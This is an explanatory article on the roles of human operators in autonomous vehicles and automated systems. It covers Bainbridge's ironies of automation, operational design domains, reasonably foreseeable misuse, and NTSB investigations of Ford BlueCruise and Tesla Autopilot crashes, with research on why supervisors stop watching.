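# Human operators in autonomous systems: use outside design limits, emergency response and supervision

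## What people still do in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car or steering a ship, and copes with changes around it without a person at the controls. Automation is broader and covers any process a machine runs by itself, from cruise control to regulating a chemical plant. In both cases, people decide where to run the machine, watch it, answer its requests for help, repair it and fetch it when it breaks down. An operator is anyone who uses, drives, advises or watches such a system while it runs. Engineers have often expected operators to matter less as the machines improve, but research in cockpits, control rooms and, more recently, on the road has given them reasons to doubt it.

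### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Jaguar operated by the robotaxi company Waymo approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Other vehicles then passed the bus, which prompted the car's software to query a remote agent about whether it was a school bus with active signals, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus, in violation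 of Texas law.

The safety of that trip depended on several people who were not at the wheel. Waymo's managers had chosen to run cars in Austin on a school morning, about two months after the school district reported five incidents that followed a software update meant to fix the problem. In other services, more people share the choice of where to use the system. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that when Uber and the British company Wayve began automated rides there in September 2026, Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, and that the cars may go anywhere in the city except its airports. Riders can also switch to an ordinary car before the automated one arrives.

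London also has supervisors, which Austin lacked. A supervisor is an operator whose main job is to watch the system and intervene when needed. In London, Uber puts a licensed private hire driver in each car to oversee the trip (Uber, 2026).

The remote helper in Austin had a narrower job. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the remote helpers for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Ryan McNamara of Waymo, answering the same questions from a US senator, wrote that Waymo's agents respond to requests from the car and never steer it, and that the software can reject their advice. In Austin, the software did not reject the helper's advice.

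People also supervise fleets. Waymo's agents do not watch a particular car or group of cars, McNamara wrote, though a specialist team handles collisions, police and towing. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, staff monitor the fleet and offer fewer cars when the helpers have too much to do.

This list is incomplete. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, 2009) lists seven human roles, including the maintainer, the rescuer who retrieves a stranded machine, and the "peer" who only shares the space with it. Peers mattered in Austin, where traffic passing the bus prompted the question.

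### Limits and levels

Every autonomous system has a design envelope, the conditions its makers designed it for and showed that it works in. For road vehicles, this is written down as the operational design domain, which may specify places, road types, speeds, weather and light. In a takeover, control passes from the automation to a person. If nobody takes over, a well-designed system should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise safer state. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, explains that for a car this usually means pulling off to the side of the road.

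SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in six levels.

| SAE level | What the automation does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | Helps with steering or with speed | Drive |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and remain ready to act |
| 3 | Drives within its envelope | Take over when the system requests it; no need to watch until then |
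| 4 | Drives within its envelope and reaches a safe stop by itself | Nothing, inside the envelope |
| 5, full automation | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, according to the NTSB. Safety drivers in London must stay ready to intervene, whatever level of automation the software is meant to reach.

Level 3 automation is contested, and Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, advise designers to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4. They argue that automation tends to fail at short notice and in the most complicated situations, so it hands control to a driver who has had no part in how the situation developed. They describe Level 3 as automation that a driver must monitor, which is stricter than SAE's definition, but their objection applies to both.

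### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the work that automation leaves to people is so hard. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes it as a solution that enlarges the problem.

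Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes two problems with designers trying to eliminate operators they consider unreliable. Designers make mistakes too, and those mistakes cause trouble in operation. Designers also automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks with little thought given to supporting them. These tasks are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

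Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. The skill depends on fine judgements of how much to adjust and when. These fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may have become a novice again. Such a person will also struggle to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers happen when something has already gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary running.

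Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they retain little from a classroom course without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

She distinguished this from knowledge of the current state of the process, which takes time to build up. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act at once hasn't had that time, and so has to decide with very little information.

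Monitoring is harder than it looks. People's attention to a display on which little happens lapses within about half an hour, so an alarm has to detect problems, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. If the computer also makes decisions faster than a person and uses more variables, the person cannot check those decisions as they are made and can judge only whether they look acceptable. But the designers installed the computer because they thought human judgement inadequate to the task. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

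She recommended that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or train on a simulator, and that shutdown be automatic wherever that is cheap and simple. If a failure runs its course in seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Training cannot cover everything, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most successful systems may also need the most spent on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She expected people to remain in the control room, partly because some kinds of operation cost too much to automate and partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human in them.

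This argument rests more on psychology than on measurement, and some of the evidence Bainbridge cited complicates it. In experiments by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Automation may therefore help most when people have the most to do. Newer evidence from medicine supports the claim that skills fade. A 2026 Bangor University commentary on London's safety drivers cites a 2025 study of clinicians who used AI during colonoscopies. Their detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% before regular use to 22.4% afterwards. The drop could have other causes, because the study only compared results before and after, but it is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

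### Strauch's review

Barry Strauch investigated accidents for the NTSB and later reexamined Bainbridge's paper in light of them. In a review also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch (2017) concluded that the ironies remained unresolved. He doubted that they would go away as long as no developer could promise a system free of unforeseen faults.

Strauch also reported that accidents had become much rarer. Around 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. When he wrote, the country had not had a fatal commercial jet accident for four years. He credited more reliable equipment, better procedures, oversight and training, and devices that warn pilots of terrain or other aircraft. I therefore take "unresolved" to mean that the industry made flying safer without eliminating the problem.

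In crashes at New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, pilots made the same error. They left their speed to the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, and failed to notice in time that the speed was wrong. In the first two crashes, the autothrottle had malfunctioned. At San Francisco it worked as designed, but it had changed to a mode that no longer controlled speed, and only a small visual cue indicated the change. Not all airlines followed Bainbridge's advice about manual practice. The airline in the San Francisco crash told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

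Strauch added another irony, that automation can hide a weakness the operator already had. He described a captain who had failed two flight examinations, passing each on the second attempt, and who usually left instrument approaches to the autopilot. In 1994, on an approach in cloud and snow to Columbus, Ohio, the autopilot held the flight path well, but the captain, who was responsible for controlling the speed, let it fall until the aircraft stalled. Cases like these are good evidence of how such failures happen but poor evidence of how often, because successful takeovers seldom lead to accident reports.

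### Three ways of failing together

People and automation can fail together because someone uses the system outside its design limits, acts wrongly or too late in an emergency, or takes an action that seems correct but is based on false information. Two of these occurred in one cruise ship accident that Strauch helped investigate.

The captain and staff captain switched on a navigation system that steers a set course, but entered a sea state that did not match the actual conditions. The ship was travelling fast in fairly shallow water and began to wander. To silence the alarms, they raised the limit on the ship's turns, which made the wandering worse, then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. This was misuse, because the software was following settings for conditions the ship was not in. The second mate knew nothing about the settings. He took manual control, as operators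 learn to do when automation behaves strangely, and his steering enlarged the swings, much as Bainbridge had described. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

Emergency action can also come too late. On a Boeing 747SP bound for San Francisco, one engine lost power, and the autopilot compensated increasingly until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots recovered and landed, but investigators thought the captain would probably have avoided the dive by taking manual control as soon as the engine failed.

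A different sort of accident happens when operators misunderstand what the system is doing. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms sounded almost at once in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The controllers attributed them to column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. The remedy is more pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for just under an hour and a half in all, and pushed more oil out through the rupture. They held to their diagnosis for over 17 hours. The alarms were real but the controllers misinterpreted them, and pumping was the right response to the problem they thought they had.

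The Austin school bus case is similar to the pipeline case, except that a person supplied the false information and the software acted on it. The reason the agent answered no matters, because a poor or outdated image would have misled the agent too. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised the possibility of a delayed connection, without evidence of one.

Distinguishing these failures is useful because a fix for one may not help with another. Software that refuses to engage on unapproved roads does not help a pilot who is out of practice. More practice with the pumps would have made the Edmonton controllers faster but would not have addressed the failure there.

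### Fewer human actions, but never none

Greater autonomy reduces human work. McNamara reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or one for roughly 43 cars, and said that requests per mile had fallen as the software improved. Motional, another robotaxi company, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. These are shares, so we can't tell from them whether the total fell. They fit Bainbridge's pattern, in which engineers automate the common cases and leave the unusual ones to people. Outsiders cannot check the rates, because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned declined to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

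The total number of requests for human help can also rise while the rate per mile falls. If better software halves the requests per mile but the fleet drives three times as far, people answer 50% more requests. Some work has little to do with how well the software drives. People have to set the system's operating limits and decide when to widen them. A car in a minimal risk condition may still need rescuing, and Motional may send field staff when remote help fails. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) found that the old ironies persisted in faster and more reliable technology, and that new ones had appeared. For instance, cheap cloud computing can make systems less dependable when developers use it to bypass company procedures.

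The difficulty of the remaining work depends a good deal on whether the machine can simply stop. If a robotaxi can pull over safely, its helper has time to think in many emergencies. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and neither can a warship in battle. Frizell and Weir would therefore avoid even Level 4 automation on board if possible, because a crew that normally has nothing to do might have to take over a damaged ship at short notice. They also describe a trade-off that applies well beyond the navy. Automation saves little labour if it can handle only a few situations, but if it can handle nearly all of them, the crew gets no practice.

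Designers are tempted to rely on the operator to handle every remaining hazard. Alexander and colleagues parody this habit as "It's ok, the operator will prevent that". They object that a person on standby is performing a safety function, and anyone who relies on that function has to show that the person can perform it.

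## Using a system outside the conditions it was designed for

Designers can show that a machine is safe only in conditions that somebody has described. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, argue that this description matters more for autonomous systems. Designers can leave gaps in the description for an ordinary machine because they trust a person to notice trouble and react safely. They cannot always count on that person when the system is autonomous, so they have to work out the dangerous situations beforehand.

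### Writing the envelope down

An envelope covers roads, speeds and weather. Osborne and Hawkins, computer scientists at the University of York, recommend that designers also specify when and for how long the system may run, which zones it must avoid, and what fixed and moving objects it will meet. If a car is only partly automated, the envelope has to include the user too, because the system is safe only with a sober driver who is watching the road.

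Osborne and Hawkins advise against listing everything a delivery robot might meet in an office, down to the colour of people's clothes and whether they wear hats, because most of the list would have no bearing on safety and it might lead designers to build sensors they don't need. They prefer to start with broad entries, such as "moisture", and add detail when a safety analysis requires it. Moisture might matter because it makes the floor slippery or because it obscures a camera lens, and designers can't tell which until they have chosen the tyres and the camera.

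Engineers also disagree about what an operational design domain is. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions. One describes the conditions in which designers meant the system to function, and another describes those in which the vehicle can operate safely. A car can be in conditions that fit the first definition but not the second if its maker lets the software run where the sensors aren't good enough.

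An envelope can have more than one limit. Osborne and Hawkins propose a reduced envelope for when a part has failed or conditions have worsened, so that the system can continue under restrictions. If the system goes outside the reduced envelope, it may need a takeover or a minimal risk condition.

### How people end up outside it

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, distinguishes between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is a person's decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help, as when people turn off an alarm that sounds too often. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without due regard for how it affects the people who work with it. An investigator who looks only for misuse will therefore miss anything the designers contributed.

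People can misuse a system without realising it, because they don't know its limits. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found signs of this among Ford owners. Its *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) covers 2,004 reports of incidents that did not end in a crash. The reports included a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had failed to react to a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. Owners often wrote that they had expected the car to slow down and had to brake hard themselves.

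Manufacturers often state a limit only in the owner's manual, and drivers' habits differ considerably from its instructions. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a study of drivers whose cars required them to keep their hands on the wheel. These drivers set off a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

A product's name can also suggest uses that its manual rules out. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five partial automation systems, identified only by name. When asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Even owners, who know more about their system than its name, can misjudge what it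 can do. In a later IIHS study that the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

If a car lets its driver switch the system on on a particular road, the driver may also reasonably suppose that it works there, and each uneventful trip strengthens that belief. The NTSB describes drivers who learn to trust the system in conditions such as a straight road with little traffic and stop paying attention, although the system will eventually encounter something it cannot handle.

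### Tesla's Autopilot

In 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing the highway. It was the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated. Tesla's manual recommended Autopilot's steering for highways with on- and off-ramps and no cross traffic, but the software allowed drivers to use it elsewhere. The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that.

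The NTSB responded by asking six carmakers to build in safeguards against use outside the conditions their systems were designed for. Similar crashes followed. In 2018 a driver in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone when his Tesla crashed, and in 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled roughly 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, for a software update that added alerts and checks on the driver. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot the following April, having counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. CBT News' *NHTSA opens initial investigation into Ford BlueCruise* reported that the agency reopened the case almost at once to determine whether the recall had left important safety problems unsolved.

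Ford did not make cars with partial automation when the NTSB wrote to the six carmakers. When it introduced its BlueCruise system in 2021, it included much of what the NTSB had asked for. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the hands-free mode works only on highways that Ford has approved and mapped. Two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise in early 2024 are therefore a good test of how effective these safeguards are.

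### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. It was in a long-term work zone where the speed limit dropped from 55 to 45 mph, and had passed signs showing the lower limit at four places in the last mile. Ahead, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The driver of a car in front of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered before the Ford struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

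The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above the legal limit of 0.08. She was also probably using a phone, held in a position where the car's camera system registered her as watching the road.

In hands-free mode, BlueCruise can cruise at up to 80 mph. The driver had entered that mode at 78 mph, 86 seconds before the crash. Ford also fitted an optional cruise control that reads speed limits from road signs and a digital map, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to cruise at up to 20 mph above the limit.

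The car kept no record of whether this speed-limit feature was on. The NTSB inferred, reasonably but indirectly, that it was off, because 72 mph is more than 20 mph above the work zone's limit of 45. That inference assumes that the camera had read the work zone's signs. The car's map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, under which the feature would have allowed 75. The NTSB thinks the camera should have read the signs, which were clearly visible and took precedence over the map.

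The work zone did not cause BlueCruise to stop or slow down. Closed or narrowed lanes usually switch off the hands-free mode, but these lanes had been narrowed only from 12 feet to 11, which was within the system's limits. A lower speed limit has no effect unless the speed-limit feature is on.

Ford designed the cruise control, which sets the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving. NHTSA gives the threshold as 62 mph. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford was worried that sudden braking for no reason would endanger the traffic behind. The manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention this limit.

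Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and it was on. It can brake for stationary vehicles, but only when the camera and radar together identify a hazard with a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The combined sensors registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking turned off, but that setting did not cause this crash.

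### What the extra speed cost

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it needs to brake:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The table is calculated for an alert driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is a hard stop on a dry road. The speed in the middle row is the highest that the speed-limit feature would have allowed in the work zone.

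| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 mph (32.2 m/s) | 48 m | 74 m | 122 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 44 m | 60 m | 104 m |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 30 m | 29 m | 59 m |

The first speed is 1.6 times the last, but its stopping distance is more than twice as long, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

According to the NTSB, the bend and the slope would have let a driver on an empty road see the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away. An alert driver could have stopped in that distance from either 45 or 72 mph, but could have delayed braking by only about one more second at 72 mph, compared with about five at 45 mph.

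The car that swerved had blocked the view of the Elantra for some of that distance. The NTSB could not establish when that car changed lanes, but the view had probably cleared by two seconds before the crash, when the Ford's sensors detected a vehicle, probably the same car, in the centre lane just past the Elantra. The Ford was then about 64 metres from the Elantra. On the table's assumptions, a driver who first saw the Elantra at that distance would still have hit it at about 64 mph when starting from 72 mph, and at about 53 mph when starting from 65 mph. From 45 mph, the same driver would have stopped roughly five metres short of it.

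At its most permissive setting, the speed-limit feature would have done little good. It would have cut the speed by only 7 mph and, if NHTSA's threshold is right, left the car going too fast for the cruise control to respond to stopped vehicles.

### The driver's misuse and Ford's design

The driver misused the car by driving drunk, going 27 mph over the limit and probably looking at a phone, all of which Ford's instructions or the law prohibited. The NTSB listed her failure to respond as the first cause and attributed it to alcohol and distraction. It listed her speed as a contributing cause, followed by Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise, which allowed her to drive that fast in a work zone.

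But the car was within Ford's operating limits for BlueCruise when it hit the Elantra, so switching the system on there was not misuse by Ford's definition. This stretch of Interstate 95 was on Ford's list of approved roads, the lanes were wide enough and clearly marked, and the speed was below 80 mph. Yet the NTSB concluded that a stationary vehicle, at night and at highway speed, was probably beyond what the car's collision warning and emergency braking could handle. The crash illustrates the difference between two definitions that Osborne and Hawkins collected, one based on where a system is meant to run and the other on where it is safe.

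A sober driver obeying the law would have gone through the Philadelphia work zone at 45 mph and had time to stop. On a highway with a 70 mph limit, however, the same driver could legally cruise above 65 mph, where the cruise control ignores stopped cars. The limit was 70 mph in San Antonio, Texas, where another Mach-E on BlueCruise, going about 75 mph, had killed a driver eight days before the Philadelphia crash. The speeding in Philadelphia was misuse, but the 65 mph cutoff is part of Ford's design, and drivers can exceed it without misusing the system.

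### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Carmakers have an international standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The sensors or software may work as built but be inadequate for the situation, or a person may use the system in a way its maker did not intend.

Under the standard, makers should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. This excludes deliberate alterations to the system. Some misuse creates a hazard directly, such as switching on a highway system in a city street. Other misuse makes a hazard harder to control, as when a driver stops watching and so cannot correct the car's mistakes. The maker is supposed to assess the risk and, if it is unreasonable, change the design or restrict the system's use, then test the result.

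By this definition, nearly everything the Philadelphia driver did was foreseeable. Drivers speed and look at their phones. About 30% of US road deaths between 2020 and 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol, according to figures the NTSB cites. A maker can be sure that some customers will drive drunk in work zones, even if it cannot predict which ones.

A maker that foresees misuse does not have to prevent all of it. The standard requires the absence of unreasonable risk, so people can disagree about whether a given precaution is worth taking.

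### Four ways to keep people inside

Makers have four main tools for keeping people inside the envelope.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Misuse by people who did not know the limit | People who know it and carry on | Little to build, but people tune out frequent alerts |
| Geographic lock | Use on unsuitable roads | Temporary changes on approved roads | Mapping, upkeep and lost convenience |
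| Speed limit | Speeds beyond what sensors and brakes can handle | Inattention at lower speeds | Slower trips, and errors when the car misreads the limit |
| Refusal to engage | Use when a required condition is missing | Conditions the car cannot detect | False refusals, and abrupt handovers if a condition lapses on the road |

Warnings are the weakest of these. If Ford had printed the 65 mph cutoff in the manual, some owners would have been less surprised. But the NTSB found that ignorance of the system's abilities was not a factor in either Ford crash or in the earlier crashes it had investigated. That finding is shaky in the Philadelphia case, because investigators never interviewed the driver and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. The Mountain View driver, however, probably knew without a manual that he shouldn't play games while driving.

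A geographic lock doesn't depend on the driver's cooperation. If one had covered all of Autopilot's functions, it would have kept the system off at Williston, where trucks could cross the road. A lock need not be very inconvenient either. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works on 97% of US and Canadian highways that have no intersections or traffic signals, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. But Ford's lock covers only the hands-free mode, and drivers can use the hands-on version on most roads with suitable lane markings. A lock also depends on its map, and Ford's map had an outdated speed limit for the work zone.

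A system's speed cap can adjust to conditions that a map misses. The NTSB suggests that a car could allow less speeding in work zones, which would amount to the reduced envelope that Osborne and Hawkins propose. Ford's existing caps do little, because if a driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to the hands-on version, which has a cap of 113 mph. A 60 mph cap would keep the cruise control in the range where it can respond to stopped cars, but the car would be slower than most traffic on a 70 mph highway, and many drivers would probably turn the system off.

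Refusing to engage works best before a trip or when the driver switches the system on. BlueCruise already refuses if it cannot detect lane markings or if the driver is looking away. It could just as easily refuse when emergency braking is off, with almost no inconvenience to drivers. Shutting off partway through a trip is riskier. If the system had shut off at the edge of the work zone, it would have left a drunk driver in control of a car going over 70 mph, so it would be safer for the system to slow the car first.

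Refusing to turn on the automation also fails to stop a drunk driver, who can still drive by hand. The NTSB has therefore asked NHTSA since 2022 to require technology that can stop or limit the car itself. Congress ordered a rule on impaired driving technology by November 2024. NHTSA missed that deadline, and the last step on its published schedule was to finish analyzing public comments in November 2026.

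A maker can also extend the conditions a system is designed for to cover how drivers use it. A US rule issued in 2024 will require automatic emergency braking on new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent a collision. Most cars must comply by September 2029. The NTSB calculated that if a car traveling at 74 mph began braking at the same distance from a stopped vehicle as the rule would require at 62 mph, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. According to a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

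The case for restrictions depends partly on whether partial automation makes driving safer. If it does, some safety is lost whenever the system will not engage or an annoyed driver switches it off. An IIHS comparison of cars from two manufacturers found that those with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only warnings and emergency braking. This suggests that restrictions mostly inconvenience drivers, though the cars dated from 2013 to 2019 and newer systems may do better.

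### Who is responsible

The case against the driver starts with the fact that a person using partial automation (Level 2) is still driving. Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." A carmaker doesn't force anyone to drink, speed or pick up a phone, and the same driver might well have crashed an ordinary car that night. Crashes like this also appear to be rare. When NHTSA escalated its investigation in January 2025, it listed four collisions with stationary vehicles or objects, two of them fatal, among about 129,000 Mach-Es with BlueCruise.

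That count is probably too low. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators called about it. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses some crashes involving partial automation. Still, this evidence does not suggest that most BlueCruise users come to harm.

Some drivers also override the automation. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver of a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had pressed the accelerator all the way down. It is hard to blame the maker for a speed that the driver commanded, although a maker might still design a car to check such a command.

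The argument for blaming the maker is that it knows the system's limits and can change the design. Ford knew that above 65 mph its cruise control would not slow down for stopped cars, but the manual did not include this. Ford also chose the 20 mph tolerance and made the speed-limit feature optional. These choices affect every car it sells, including those with tired or careless drivers. The NTSB considered it an ineffective safety strategy to expect drivers to understand the system's limits and weigh the risks of speeding. Parasuraman and Riley call a design that disregards how people will behave "abuse", although the NTSB did not apply the term to Ford.

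A jury can find a manufacturer partly at fault for a crash even when the driver was distracted. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the US site Electrek.

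The Philadelphia driver can deserve most of the blame for what she did, and Ford can still be the party best placed to prevent the next crash. One software change can reach every new car, whereas warnings and punishments have to influence drivers one at a time, and some will be drunk. The argument for the maker's responsibility is weakest where a precaution would burden many careful drivers to stop a few reckless ones, but requiring emergency braking to stay on burdens hardly anyone.

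### Where the cases stand

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in a federal appeals court. They asked the court to throw out the verdict against the company or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a cap in Florida law. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver assistance systems had stalled in committee in March, 快科技 reported, though its sponsor could bring it back.

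NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise is in the engineering analysis stage, which must come before any decision to seek a recall. The investigation was still open shortly before the NTSB met in March 2026 to consider the two crashes, according to CBT News' *NTSB to hold hearing on BlueCruise crashes*.

In April the NTSB (2026) wrote to Ford's chief executive, asking the company to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on and to set speed tolerances that suit the system's abilities, the traffic and the road. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds. It requested answers within 90 days, but it cannot compel anyone to act. Its requests to Ford cover only new vehicles, so the roughly 129,000 Mach-Es that NHTSA is investigating would change only through a recall or if Ford chose to change them.

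## Why onboard supervisors stop watching

Geographic locks, speed caps and refusals to engage all leave some hazards to the person in the driver's seat, who has to be watching when one appears. Private drivers using partial automation and employees paid to supervise test cars both tend to stop watching. Their reasons only partly overlap, so a remedy that suits an employer may be useless to a car owner.

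### How attention slips

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, for two hours. The pointer took a double step twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, and the watcher had to press a key each time. People missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and over a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

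People are also more likely to miss a hazard at a glance when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people saw very short clips of road scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds to reach 80% accuracy, and older viewers about 0.45 seconds. Viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the clips contained one, and a stopped car on a quiet motorway at night is much rarer than that.

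Operators watch even less closely when they trust the automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which people were supposed to catch. For some people its reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation had varied.

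In the same experiments, people who only had to monitor caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's result, since his watchers had nothing else to do either. Perhaps 30 minutes was too short for the decline to show, or the display was easier to read. Whatever the reason, having a second task caused many of the missed failures.

Partial automation gives drivers very little to do, so they turn to other tasks. Field studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers use phones and in-car screens more, and look away from the road for longer at a time, when the car is steering than when they are steering themselves.

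A driver who looks away also loses track of which cars are nearby and how quickly the gaps are closing, and a quick look up does not immediately restore that awareness. In a 2006 simulator study that the NTSB describes, people drove by hand, and a hazard appeared just as they looked back from an in-car display, about 2.5 seconds before a potential collision. After glances at the display of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

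Knowing about this problem offers limited protection against it. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026) that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but leaves the lane-centring off because she knows she would get distracted.

### A private driver in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. His Ford hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane and killed the person driving it. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

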